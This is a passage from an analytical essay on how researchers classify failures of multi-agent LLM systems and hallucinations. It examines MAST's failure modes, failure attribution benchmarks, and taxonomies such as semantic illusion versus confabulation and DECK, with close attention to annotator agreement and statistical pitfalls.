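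| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 conversation reset; 2.2 failing to ask for clarification; 2.3 task derailment; 2.4 withholding information; 2.5 ignoring another agent's input; 2.6 mismatch between reasoning and action |
| Task verification | 3.1 premature termination; 3.2 no or incomplete verification; 3.3 incorrect verification |

The expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. They worked in three rounds of five traces each and revised the definitions between rounds. The figure therefore measures agreement among people who had already discussed their disagreements, and it is based on very few traces. If a failure mode occurs in only one of five traces, there is almost no evidence of whether the annotators agree on it.

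Cemri and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which human annotators applied the finished definitions to two systems that had not been used to develop them. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.79. This is the best evidence that MAST carries over, although it doesn't show whether people outside the project would agree as closely.

A model annotator then labelled more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77, much higher than Beesetty's judge achieved with its original prompt, but this single figure covers all fourteen modes.

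The modes also overlap, with correlations of up to 0.63 between pairs, which means that one mode can account for about 40 percent of the variation in another. One failure may lead to another, as when an agent that misses its stopping condition repeats its last step, or an annotator may count the same evidence under two headings, as in the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty.

### What became of step repetition

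Later researchers have variously merged MAST's step repetition mode with another mode, split it in two, or dropped it. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent frameworks on 200 web tasks and had people label the 536 failures. They reduced MAST's modes to four patterns, one of which, "repeated or stalled progress", combines step repetition with being unaware of termination conditions.

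*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate a browser or desktop, and splits the repetition mode in two. Repetition is a planning failure if the agent cannot come up with an alternative, and a feedback failure if the agent has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action changed nothing. In one case, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results".

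*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different parties and keep their own private records. Its taxonomy has no counterpart to step repetition, on the reasoning that this failure requires a process the agents share. The 27 clicks are evidence against that reasoning, because they came from a lone agent, which shares its process with nobody. Blind repetition was the most common failure in the computer-use study, accounting for 36 of 122 genuine failures, and planning loops accounted for another 20. The behaviour carries over easily to new systems, but researchers keep changing how they define the category.

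The boundary between planning and feedback has the clearest rationale of these. An agent with no alternative plan needs better planning, while one that doesn't notice that the screen hasn't changed needs a better way to check whether its actions worked. But it is difficult to tell from a trace which of the two problems occurred. Dong and colleagues had two model judges review every run, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.71 on whether the agent had really failed but only 0.41 on the diagnosis.

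Agreement was even lower for the merged category, repeated or stalled progress. Three annotators in the study by Luan and colleagues marked every pattern they saw in each failure, and their kappa was 0.374 for this category, against 0.69 to 0.72 for the other three patterns. The category is hard to label partly because trying again is often sensible. Under the guidelines, repetition counts only after it is clear from the trace that the current plan can't work, and one justified retry is allowed. A fourth annotator, who reviewed all the labels, added this pattern to 86 failures in which none of the other three had marked it, or 30 percent of its final total of 288.

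### Four patterns for 536 failures

Luan and colleagues also asked each annotator to pick one primary pattern per failure, and kappa for this choice was 0.62. This is lower than MAST's 0.88, but the difference doesn't show that the categories carry over poorly to new systems. Two of the three frameworks, AG2 and Magentic-One, are among the seven in MAST's data, and the categories, annotators and labelling task also differed.

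The kappa of 0.62 is doubtful. Any two annotators chose the same primary pattern 90 percent of the time, and at that rate kappa can be as low as 0.62 only if one pattern received at least 84 percent of the labels. The most common pattern has 38 percent in the final annotations, and the fourth annotator changed too few records to account for the difference, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

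Overlap is a bigger problem for the patterns than disagreement. The average failure received 2.77 of the four labels. Inconsistency between plan, action and outcome applied to 87 percent of failures, and violation of a task constraint to 82 percent, so neither label distinguishes well between failures. The primary pattern is more selective, but the guidelines set no fixed order like the one Beesetty's program used, so it depends on each annotator's judgement of which label best indicates a repair. Luan and colleagues describe the patterns as symptoms and don't claim that each has its own cause.

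They kept only the most prevalent patterns, which left eight MAST modes without a counterpart, including the whole verification group. Dong and colleagues still found failures of this kind in agents, with eight cases of premature stopping and four of missed or incorrect verification. The two studies' category lists differ partly because of what each team chose to keep, so comparing the lists is not enough to show that verification failures are peculiar to computer-use agents.

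### Failures outside MAST

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures from software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and 397 from research papers, and developed a taxonomy of 65 types. They inspected 50 of the GitHub failures at random and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, which is the most striking figure against MAST carrying over to new systems.

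Much of this gap comes from a difference in scope. Li and colleagues attribute 47.5 percent of the GitHub failures to conditions outside the agent, such as an external service that was unavailable or had changed. Cemri and colleagues were studying how agents work together, and a service outage is not a coordination failure. In the other direction, every MAST mode matches at least one of the 65 types, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination.

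It is also hard to judge consistently what a taxonomy can express. Li and colleagues checked 50 failures in two ways, by inspecting each one and by matching their failure types to MAST's modes. The matching method counted 33 failures that MAST could not express. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of about 0.32.

They froze their own taxonomy and used it to code 69 failures from newer papers, and 68 fit one of its types. High coverage is easy to achieve with 65 types, including general ones for cases where only the responsible party is clear. The result shows that the taxonomy is broad, but not that the boundaries between its types are in the right place. Two people who labelled the same GitHub failures agreed on the type with a kappa of 0.65.

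Li and colleagues also compared the labels with how developers fixed the failures. Among 50 failures that arose while agents were carrying out actions, 17 had a visible fix. Developers fixed all ten failures labeled as external by changing something outside the agent, and four of the seven labeled as agent failures by changing the agent itself. However, the record of a failure could include its fix, so annotators may have used the fix to choose the label. If they did, these results are weaker evidence that the distinction predicts something useful.

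Sometimes a label is reused with a different meaning. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents had to settle on a probability. Two of them match a MAST group but not a specific mode. In the third, the agents drifted towards the midpoint of their estimates. The paper gives the nearest match as mode 2.4, which it describes as "state desynchronization", but mode 2.4 in MAST is withholding information.

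Withholding information can stop being a failure when agents represent different parties. If one agent is buying a car for its user and another is selling it for a dealer, the buyer's agent is doing its job when it conceals the highest price its user would pay, although a colleague who concealed a requirement on a shared software project would be at fault. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* classifies such modes as "reframed" because their meaning depends on whom the agent serves.

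### Which step to blame

To repair a system, developers also need to know where a run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, and annotators can disagree about it too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a dataset of 289 runs. Three experts independently marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure. The researchers deliberately did not tell them what a correct approach would look like.

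All three experts marked only 16.2 percent of the steps that any of them marked. Exactly two marked 27.8 percent, and just one marked 56.1 percent. According to In and colleagues, the experts disagreed because people expect different things from the agents. For the same question, one analyst may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts that they began by writing code.

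The 16.2 percent figure understates how much the experts agreed, because it leaves out the steps that nobody marked and requires all the experts to agree. The same percentages imply an F1 of about 0.48 between pairs of experts, close to the 0.51 that Almaghout and colleagues found when people marked errors of any type in translations.

Annotators agreed more on the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Three annotators named one responsible agent and one decisive step for each of 220 failures. Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Differences between the systems explain little of why agreement was higher than on MP-Bench, since 176 of the failures come from two frameworks and two task collections that MP-Bench also uses.

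The instructions differed much more. Annotators had to name exactly one step, which Chen and colleagues defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check it but misses the error, annotators mark the checker's step. The annotators could also read the full input that each agent had received. In an earlier dataset that recorded only outputs, Chen and colleagues found that at least 21 percent of failures could not be attributed reliably. The comparison is limited because alpha and a share of marked steps are different statistics. The researchers also describe the first round as dividing the traces evenly among the annotators, which leaves it unclear how many traces more than one person labelled.

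Annotators can also agree well under a different rule that blames a different agent. Luan and colleagues told three annotators to choose the earliest step with an error that someone could act on, which in the example would normally be the step where an agent invented the fact. All three chose the same step in 73.9 percent of failures. The rule was fairly easy to apply, since in 71 percent of failures the blamed step had only two or three steps before it. As with the opposite rules for partly wrong answers in Arabic, people can follow either rule, so their agreement can't show which agent is really responsible.

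Experiments could test whether a failed run has a single decisive step. A researcher could restart the run many times from each step and estimate the probability of success. Many restarts are needed because agents' results vary even under fixed conditions. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. If the chance of success fell from 60 to 5 percent at one step, that step would be decisive whatever the annotators thought. If it fell by a few points at every step, picking one as decisive would be a convention, like the threshold for high blood pressure. Chen and colleagues restarted runs after correcting a suspected mistake, but they checked only the next three steps, not whether the task succeeded.

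### Local categories or new failures

A failure category can be real even if it doesn't carry over to a new system. Electric cars can't have a blocked fuel filter, but a blocked fuel filter is still a real fault. Some of the changes to MAST reflect similar differences between systems. An agent that operates a screen can click the wrong part of it, and an agent that has to protect its user's secrets from other agents can reveal them. Agents that only exchange messages within one team can't fail in these ways. Adding categories for these failures is not evidence against the existing ones.

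The changes to step repetition are different, because the behaviour appeared in the new systems and researchers still changed what the category covered. Here the categories seem specific to each study's purpose at least as much as to the system's design. Luan and colleagues wanted patterns they could match to repair instructions, while Dong and colleagues wanted to locate failures within an agent's cycle of planning, acting and checking.

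It is harder to tell whether communication failures between agents carry over. Dong and colleagues reinterpret them as a single agent losing information between its own steps. The underlying failure may be the same however many agents are involved, or the two cases may have only the loss of information in common. Nobody has shown that a remedy for one works on the other.

MAST's broader behaviours seem to carry over to new systems better than its exact modes. None of the adaptations tests this directly, because each changed the systems, the definitions and the annotators together. A cleaner study would have the same people apply MAST's original definitions to old and new systems, and would let them answer "no mode fits". If agreement on a mode stayed high for the old systems but fell for the new ones, its definition would be specific to the old systems. If agreement stayed high but people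 chose "no mode fits" more often for the new systems, those systems would be failing in new ways. The study would need repeated runs of each task, since Luan and colleagues reproduced the same failure only 68 percent of the time when they reran an unchanged system from the start.

Another way to test the categories is to see whether repairs work better when they match the type of failure. Luan and colleagues have already built most of this test. Their program detects the four patterns, returns to a suspicious step and gives the agent an instruction suited to the pattern. This repaired 20.15 percent of failures, compared with 3.73 percent when the program returned to a random step and gave no information about symptoms. The gain could come from choosing a better step, from the instruction, or from both. Giving the agent the instruction for the wrong pattern at the same step would show whether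 the category matters.

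## Whether error types respond differently to rewording and correction

Researchers test whether two types of error differ by applying the same intervention to both and comparing the effects. Giving an agent the repair instruction for the wrong pattern is one example of this test. If rewording a question corrects many errors of one type and almost none of the other, the types differ in more than their labels.

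If rewording corrects one type of error more often than another, the two types may be different kinds of failure, or one may just come from harder questions. Testing a second remedy can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose, as an invented example, that rewording corrects 30 percent of type A errors and 5 percent of type B. If supplying a document corrects 40 percent of A and 15 percent of B, difficulty can still explain both results, because A is easier to fix each time. But if the document corrects 15 percent of A and 40 percent of B, a single scale of difficulty can't explain both. A reversal like this is much better evidence of two kinds of error than a gap in the same direction under both remedies.

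### Asking one question thirty ways

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, which also contains the audit of definitions described earlier, reports the most complete experiment of this sort. Hazel Kim and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model expresses no uncertainty. They then sort errors by how the model responds to a reworded question.

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one equivalent prompt recovers the correct answer. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.
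- **Confabulation:** no equivalent prompt recovers the answer, and the model never expresses uncertainty. Neurologists use the word for false memories that fill a gap without any intent to deceive.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no equivalent prompt recovers the answer, but at least once the model says that it doesn't know or isn't sure.

The hypothesis is that illusions occur when a model contains the relevant information but uses it inconsistently, and confabulations occur when that information is missing or inaccessible. If so, simple changes to the prompt should fix illusions, while correcting confabulations should require new information.

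A program assigns the labels by checking the responses in a fixed order.

1. If the answer to the original prompt is correct, there is no error.
2. Otherwise, if the answer under any other condition is correct, the label is semantic illusion.
3. If no answer is correct but any response expresses uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty.
4. In all remaining cases, the label is confabulation.

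One correct answer therefore outweighs any number of wrong answers or refusals. Taken literally, the rule gives the label "semantic illusion" to a model that declines the original question but answers one paraphrase correctly. That case would count as a hallucination even though the model's first response asserted nothing.

Kim and colleagues took questions with short, unambiguous answers from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two public collections of factual questions, and had the models answer from memory. They used generative AI to write 30 paraphrases of each question and checked that these kept the meaning and gave no hints. They combined the paraphrases with three instructions that asked for the answer alone, and with five decoding settings, one that always picks the most probable token and four that add some randomness. The main tests used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.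 Each label applies to a question for a particular model, so the same question can be labeled an illusion for one model and a confabulation for the other.

Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed with labels based on all thirty at a kappa of about 0.8, and Kim and colleagues recommend ten as a practical default. The labels also varied less than the wording. At the most random decoding setting, Llama's responses were identical 34 percent of the time, but their labels agreed 85 percent of the time.

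Some of that kappa comes from the design, because the ten paraphrases are a subset of the thirty. A correct answer found among the ten is also among the thirty, so an illusion can never become a confabulation. The researchers found that 18 to 24 percent of confabulations became illusions, depending on the number of paraphrases. They therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, and describe the labels as diagnostics rather than intrinsic properties of a model.

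### Permission to say "I don't know"

In a second version of the labelling, Kim and colleagues added a fourth instruction, which tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. The table gives each label's share of the errors, with ten paraphrases.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
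| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Adding one instruction removed about nine in ten confabulations. In this taxonomy, "confident" means only that the model expressed no doubt, and the three original instructions left little room to express any. One of them ends with "Output only the answer." A model that follows that instruction will look confident whatever its internal state, so most of these confabulations were labeled confident because of the format.

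A single "I don't know" under any condition changes the label, even if the model asserted a wrong answer under all the others. The fall therefore doesn't show that the models usually declined these questions once they had the option.

The boundary around semantic illusions barely moved. Errors that no condition corrected made up 38 percent of the total under the answer-only instructions and 36 percent with the extra instruction. Whether some prompt can recover the answer therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model and a question. Whether an unrecoverable error counts as a confabulation depends largely on whether the prompt gives the model an alternative to answering, so that boundary is mostly a convention of the test. It still affects headline figures, since adding the instruction reduces the combined share of illusions and confabulations from 98 to 68 percent of errors without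 any change to the model.

### What fourteen methods could correct

Kim and colleagues next ran fourteen published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some change how the model generates text, for example by contrasting the outputs of different layers. Others check a finished answer, and a third group brings in outside knowledge. Seven of the methods rely on estimating the model's uncertainty from its wording, its internal numbers or the variation between sampled answers. The table gives averages for those seven. "Corrected" means the share of detected errors that the method turned into right answers.

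| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Corrected, answer-only | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Illusions were more than seven times as likely as confabulations to be corrected under the answer-only instructions. The difference was about 26 points, compared with a typical variation between methods of 7 or 8 points. This difference remained after a change of instructions that removed most errors from the confabulation category.

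In detection, however, these methods missed illusions and confabulations equally often under the answer-only instructions. A gap appears when the model may decline to answer, but it is hard to interpret because confabulations are then only 4 percent of errors and the methods' miss rates vary by more than 30 points.

Methods that use the model's internal numbers detected confabulations better than illusions, however many paraphrases the researchers used for labelling. Methods that use uncertainty expressed in the model's wording did worst on confabulations. This is one hint of a reversal that harder questions alone would not produce. But the comparison includes only four methods of the first kind and two of the second, with one method counted in both groups.

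### Is the result circular?

Confabulations are defined as errors that no tested rewording fixes, so if the fourteen methods worked by rewording the question, they would fail on confabulations by definition.

Kim and colleagues reply that they used the paraphrases only for labelling. The methods received only the original prompt, without the paraphrases or labels. The gap also appeared for methods that don't use paraphrasing, including some that change the decoding or work on internal states. They conclude that the taxonomy predicts which interventions succeed, and that this result doesn't simply follow from how the error types were defined.

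This answers the simple version of the objection, but not the subtler one that correction methods may work better on illusions merely because they make the model answer again. The labelling step estimates how often a model gets a question right, and questions it never gets right are labelled confabulations. A new attempt is more likely to succeed on a question the model sometimes gets right. For the median illusion, Gemma was right on 17 percent of the variants and Llama on 13 percent, so merely asking again should correct some illusions and hardly any confabulations. The fourteen methods do not include a plain retry, so it is unclear how much of the 29.5 percent they added.

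The labels still have utility in Kendell and Jablensky's sense, because a developer who finds that an error is an illusion has a good reason to try simple fixes before building a search system. But the same gap would appear if questions differed only in difficulty.

If confabulations come from missing facts, methods that supply outside knowledge should correct them more often than illusions. These were the only methods to correct confabulations at a rate clearly above zero, about 20 percent, which fits the theory. But like the other methods, they corrected illusions more often. Kim and colleagues suspect that the methods often failed to supply the missing fact. That is plausible, since a retrieved page about the right person may not give their birthday. Researchers could check by comparing correction rates for the two types only where the added text contained the answer.

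### How luck turns a confabulation into an illusion

The rule that one correct answer is enough creates a second problem. As an illustration, suppose a model doesn't know an answer but guesses right 5 percent of the time, and that each try is independent. If *p* is the chance of success on one try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly on each independent try, its chance of at least one correct answer in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) averages this chance over many problems to get a standard measure called pass@*k*. Suppose *p* = 0.05 and one correct answer among the variants is enough to label an error a "semantic illusion." The same ignorance would then get that label in 40 percent of cases with ten variants (1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40) and 79 percent with thirty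 (1 − 0.95^30 = 0.79).

| Chance of a right guess on each try | At least one hit in 10 | At least one hit in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

A 5 percent chance of success is plausible when the answer is a country or a well-known composer, though it would be high for an exact date. The number of tries may also exceed the number of paraphrases, since ten paraphrases under three instructions and five decoding settings make 150 combinations. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes how, as the number of tries grows, "at least one correct" ends up measuring only whether the chance of success is above zero, not how reliably the model succeeds.

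As a check, Kim and colleagues measured whether the paraphrases made the correct answer more probable than the original question did, and found that the change centred near zero for both illusions and confabulations. This is good evidence that the paraphrases did not leak hints. But a model can guess correctly without a hint, so the result would look the same if every illusion were luck.

The stability of the labels is more helpful for judging whether luck explains the illusions. If the model had a 5 percent chance of guessing correctly on each try for every question in the illustration, labels from ten and thirty tries would agree on only 62 percent of questions, and kappa would be 0.31 instead of the observed 0.8. Luck is also an unlikely general explanation because the median illusion had about four correct variants in thirty for Llama and five for Gemma, and a model guessing at 5 percent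 would get four or more only 6 percent of the time. Guessing at that rate could explain many illusions with one or two correct variants, but not most of the others.

Neither calculation is decisive, because a model's actual attempts are not independent. Once a model has given an answer, right or wrong, it tends to repeat it when someone changes a few words of the question, so even a guess could look stable.

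An obvious remedy is to require more than one correct answer. *Beyond Pass@k* recommends reporting how many tasks a model solves at each level of reliability, and the same approach would work here. If an illusion required correct answers on at least 20 percent of thirty variants, a model guessing with a 5 percent chance of success would meet the threshold on only about one question in 300. But both models' medians are below 20 percent, so more than half of each model's illusions would also lose the label.

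Half of Llama's illusions had between one and about four correct variants in thirty, close to the confabulations, which had none. A modest change in the threshold would therefore reclassify half the category, much as with hypertension. Any natural gap between the two types is narrow. A histogram of correct variants per question would show whether the zeros form a separate cluster or are the low end of a continuous distribution.

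### Sorting errors by consistency and confidence

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) classifies errors by whether repeated samples give the same answer and by how much probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. The classification does not depend on whether the model ever gets the answer right.

| | Answers vary | Answers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift | Entrenched |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation | Knotted |

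DECK and Kim and colleagues define "confabulation" differently. If a model confidently gives the same wrong birthday however the question is worded, the error is Entrenched in DECK but a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' rule. If a model gives varied, low-probability answers and one of them is correct, the error could be a confabulation in DECK and a semantic illusion under Kim and colleagues' rule.

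DECK is meant to predict which detectors will miss which errors. A detector that compares samples should miss errors that repeat, and one that uses token probabilities should miss errors whose tokens have high probability. Both should miss Entrenched errors, which only a separate judge model could catch, preferably one with different training. Chauhan points out that some of this is true by construction. The scores that define the cells come from the same two families of detectors, so those detectors can disagree only on Drift and Knotted.

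Labels from outside the scheme give a fairer test. Chauhan predicted that unanswerable questions and questions about famous subjects would fall in Entrenched, questions about obscure subjects in Confabulation, and adversarial questions in Entrenched or Knotted. Four question types and three models gave twelve comparisons. Seven matched the prediction exactly, and the other five differed by adding or dropping a secondary cell.

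Several of the seven matches are weak. The three on famous subjects come from a set of 500 questions, of which the popularity groups cover 499, so the counts evidently include questions that the models answered correctly. A model that knows about famous people would be expected to answer questions about them consistently and confidently. For two of the models, the difference between famous and moderately popular subjects was not statistically significant. Two of the three matches on unanswerable questions are weak because the chosen consistency measure gave every question the same score. All of the questions therefore fell in the "answers repeat" column, and only token probability separated them.

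The contrast between obscure and famous subjects is better evidence. Depending on the model, 38 to 50 percent of questions about obscure subjects fell into Confabulation, compared with 4 to 16 percent of those about famous ones. Popularity, which Chauhan measured by Wikipedia page views, isn't used to define the cells, so they do carry information beyond their definitions. However, Confabulation, the predicted cell, held at most about half of the questions about obscure subjects.

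The DECK cells also depend on cutoffs, which Chauhan set for each model and dataset at the point that best separated right from wrong answers. When the cutoffs came from a different part of the data, the most common cell stayed the same in eleven of twelve comparisons, but the cells' shares moved by up to 12.4 percentage points. The taxonomy is therefore stable enough to identify the most common cell but less suited to measuring its exact share.

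Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, classify errors by confidence alone. They call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers. Models were less likely to refuse questions that led to delusions than questions that led to other errors. They also tended to reaffirm delusions when asked to reconsider, and kept them more often after fine-tuning (further training) that taught the model to reject its wrong answers. The definition of a delusion doesn't involve retraining, so this last result is real evidence that confidence matters.

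The difference in average stubbornness between delusions and other errors isn't evidence that delusions are a separate kind. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, delusions made up 20.8 percent of errors when the researchers estimated confidence from token probabilities, and 77.8 percent when they asked the model to state its confidence. Which errors count as delusions therefore depends heavily on how confidence is measured. The averages also don't show whether stubbornness jumps at the confidence cutoff or rises gradually with confidence.

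### Do detectors respond to the type or to the dataset?

Detectors offer another behavioural test, since a detector that reliably catches one type of error and misses another is responding to some difference between them. In an early attempt at this, *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and mapped the error labels of four of them onto a shared scheme based on the text of the summary. The scheme separates intrinsic from extrinsic errors, and errors in a noun phrase from errors in a predicate.

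The table gives recall, the percentage of summaries with noun-phrase errors that a detector flagged. The summaries come from two collections of news articles, CNN/DM and XSum.

| Detector | CNN/DM, intrinsic | CNN/DM, extrinsic | XSum, intrinsic | XSum, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 62.8 | 76.4 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| QAFactEval | 56.3 | 79.1 | 66.8 | 55.1 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a verdict | 56.3 | 63.2 | 83.2 | 74.2 |

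SummaC-Conv detected extrinsic errors more easily than intrinsic ones in both CNN/DM and XSum. For QAFactEval and ChatGPT, the order changed between the two collections. QAFactEval, for example, detected extrinsic errors much more easily than intrinsic ones on CNN/DM but less easily on XSum. The type label therefore predicts little about how easily an error is detected unless one also knows which collection the summary came from. XSum summaries rephrase their articles more freely and contain more errors, which may change which mistakes stand out.

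The labels were also part of the problem. Two of the datasets, XSumFaith and FRANK, cover the same XSum summaries, yet their distributions of error types differed dramatically after the mapping. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of translating FRANK's categories, which they left out of the recall figures, and partly to real disagreement about the boundaries between types. About nine in ten of the summaries behind those figures came from systems that were already dated in 2022, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The reversal is still a good reason to distrust results from a single dataset.

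*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested two families of detectors on six open models. Semantic entropy samples several answers (ten here), groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread. The other family uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic errors but did poorly on intrinsic ones, where the attention methods did better. On passages that contradict themselves, for instance, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 with Qwen2.5-7B, slightly worse than guessing, while the best attention methods reached 0.722.

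Difficulty alone can't explain why each family of detectors does best on a different type of error, but the datasets might. The questions in the extrinsic tests came without a passage, and some were about things that don't exist, while the intrinsic tests supplied a passage that was incomplete, contradictory or contrary to fact. A detector that measures attention to a passage has more information to use when a passage is supplied. Hajji and colleagues also tuned a setting of the attention methods on the benchmarks they used for the comparison, which favours those methods.

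A fairer test would compare two types of error in answers about the same passages, such as the conflicts and baseless information labeled in RAGTruth. Semantic entropy has no built-in bias toward baseless information, unlike the alignment detector discussed earlier, so a difference in its performance between the two types would be more informative.

### Training that reduces one type and increases others

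The largest crossover comes from a change in training. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 9,448 items to measure four types of failure separately: knowledge errors (wrong or outdated facts in the model's memory), missing-knowledge errors (facts it never learned), reasoning errors, and failures to follow instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the hallucination rate, defined as 100 minus the score on each group of tasks.

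| Type | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error (mathematics) | 94.99% | 89.09% | −5.90 |
| Knowledge error | 43.15% | 67.02% | +23.87 |
| Missing knowledge | 11.95% | 29.56% | +17.61 |
| Instruction-following error | 35.28% | 61.87% | +26.59 |

If all four types lay on one scale of difficulty, the same training should not reduce one and increase the other three. The pattern was different in an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model, where knowledge errors fell by 4.54 points and mathematics errors hardly changed, and a developer who tracked only the average would miss both effects.

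However, the experiment classifies errors by task rather than individually, so any failure on a mathematics problem counts as a reasoning error, even if the model reasoned well but misremembered a formula. The results therefore show that mathematics and factual recall are separable skills and that practice improves mathematics performance, which few people doubted. They don't show that two wrong answers to the same question can belong to different types.

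The sharp rise in instruction-following errors may also offer a simpler explanation for the knowledge results. A model that has stopped following instructions may lose points on factual questions even if it has retained the facts. Wu and colleagues could test this by asking the retrained model the same factual questions in several formats. If it then answered correctly, the "knowledge errors" would have been formatting errors, and the training would have increased one type of error rather than three.

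## Errors with and without the relevant knowledge in the model

A model that gets a question wrong after fine-tuning may have lost the fact, or may only have stopped giving it in the form the test expects. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) looked at 300 TriviaQA questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not afterwards, as judged by exact match with the reference answer. In 77.3 percent of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. A prompt with four worked examples brought back the right answer in 90 percent. A taxonomy that classified all 300 errors as missing knowledge would have been wrong about most of them.

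Two research teams have tried to define error types by what the model knows instead of what it outputs. Nobody can look up a fact directly in a model's parameters, so both teams infer the model's knowledge from experiments, and the usefulness of their definitions depends heavily on how good that inference is.

### Six tries at each question

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors a model makes because it lacks the answer from errors it makes despite having it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) keeps this division and adds the model's certainty as another axis. Both papers count any answer that differs from the reference as a hallucination.

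To test whether a model has the knowledge to answer a question, the researchers show it three worked examples and then have it answer the question six times. One answer uses the most probable token at every step, and the other five come from sampling at a low temperature, which allows only a little randomness. The researchers count the model as having the knowledge if all six answers are correct and as lacking it if none are. They set aside questions with one to five correct answers.

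Any question that the model never gets right already provides an error. Errors on known questions are harder to find, so the researchers provoke them by changing the prompt. Some of the new prompts tell the model to be accurate, some imitate a persona such as a nervous questioner, and some just ask for help. Another is a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and includes deliberate spelling mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, could correctly name the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". The models got between 3.7 and 13.9 percent of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

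These errors could be ordinary slips. A model with a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on each independent try would get six out of six 53 percent of the time, and would then miss one in ten of the questions it was counted as knowing. The new prompts also contain one worked example instead of three, so some of the errors may come from the missing examples rather than the added text. That would help explain why instructions to be truthful led to about as many errors as the personas did.

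The overlap between errors under different prompts is some evidence that they are not purely random. Of the known questions that a model got wrong under at least one of two prompts, Simhi and colleagues found that it got 29 to 47 percent wrong under both. If each prompt produced errors on a random 5 percent of the known questions, the overlap would be about 3 percent, and at an error rate of 12 percent it would be about 6 percent. A given model is therefore more likely to get some known questions wrong than others. But more than half of these questions were missed under only one prompt, so the label applies to a question together with a prompt. The overlap between different models is even lower, at 9 to 16 percent, so badly worded questions are unlikely to be the main cause.

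### The questions in the middle

Only 3.4 to 5.3 percent of questions fell between zero and six correct answers, and Simhi and colleagues cite this as a reason to focus on the two extremes. The table compares the questions they set aside with the errors they kept. The last column is calculated from the published percentages for prompts that tell the model to be truthful.

| Model and dataset | Six correct | One to five correct | None correct | Known questions answered wrongly |
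|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 15,829 | 816 | 7,356 | about 840 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 16,097 | 913 | 6,991 | about 640 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 15,493 | 858 | 7,650 | about 770 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 7,038 | 1,109 | 14,739 | about 830 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 7,904 | 1,220 | 13,762 | about 650 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 7,108 | 1,089 | 14,689 | about 690 |

The middle is a small share of all the questions, but in five of the six rows it is larger than the category of errors despite knowledge. HACK has no rule for the middle, so a developer who wanted to classify every error would need to add one. In 2024, Simhi and colleagues described knowledge as a spectrum and explicitly left its middle for later research.

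The test itself produces part of the nearly empty middle, which might otherwise look like Kendell and Jablensky's zone of rarity, and so like evidence of a natural boundary. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes the model's most probable answer even more probable. If the right answer is a single token with a probability of 80 percent, and one wrong answer has the other 20, the lower temperature raises the right answer's probability to 94 percent, and it comes up in all five samples 74 percent of the time. Since the most probable answer is also right, the question usually counts as fully known, even though the model originally gave the wrong answer a 20 percent probability.

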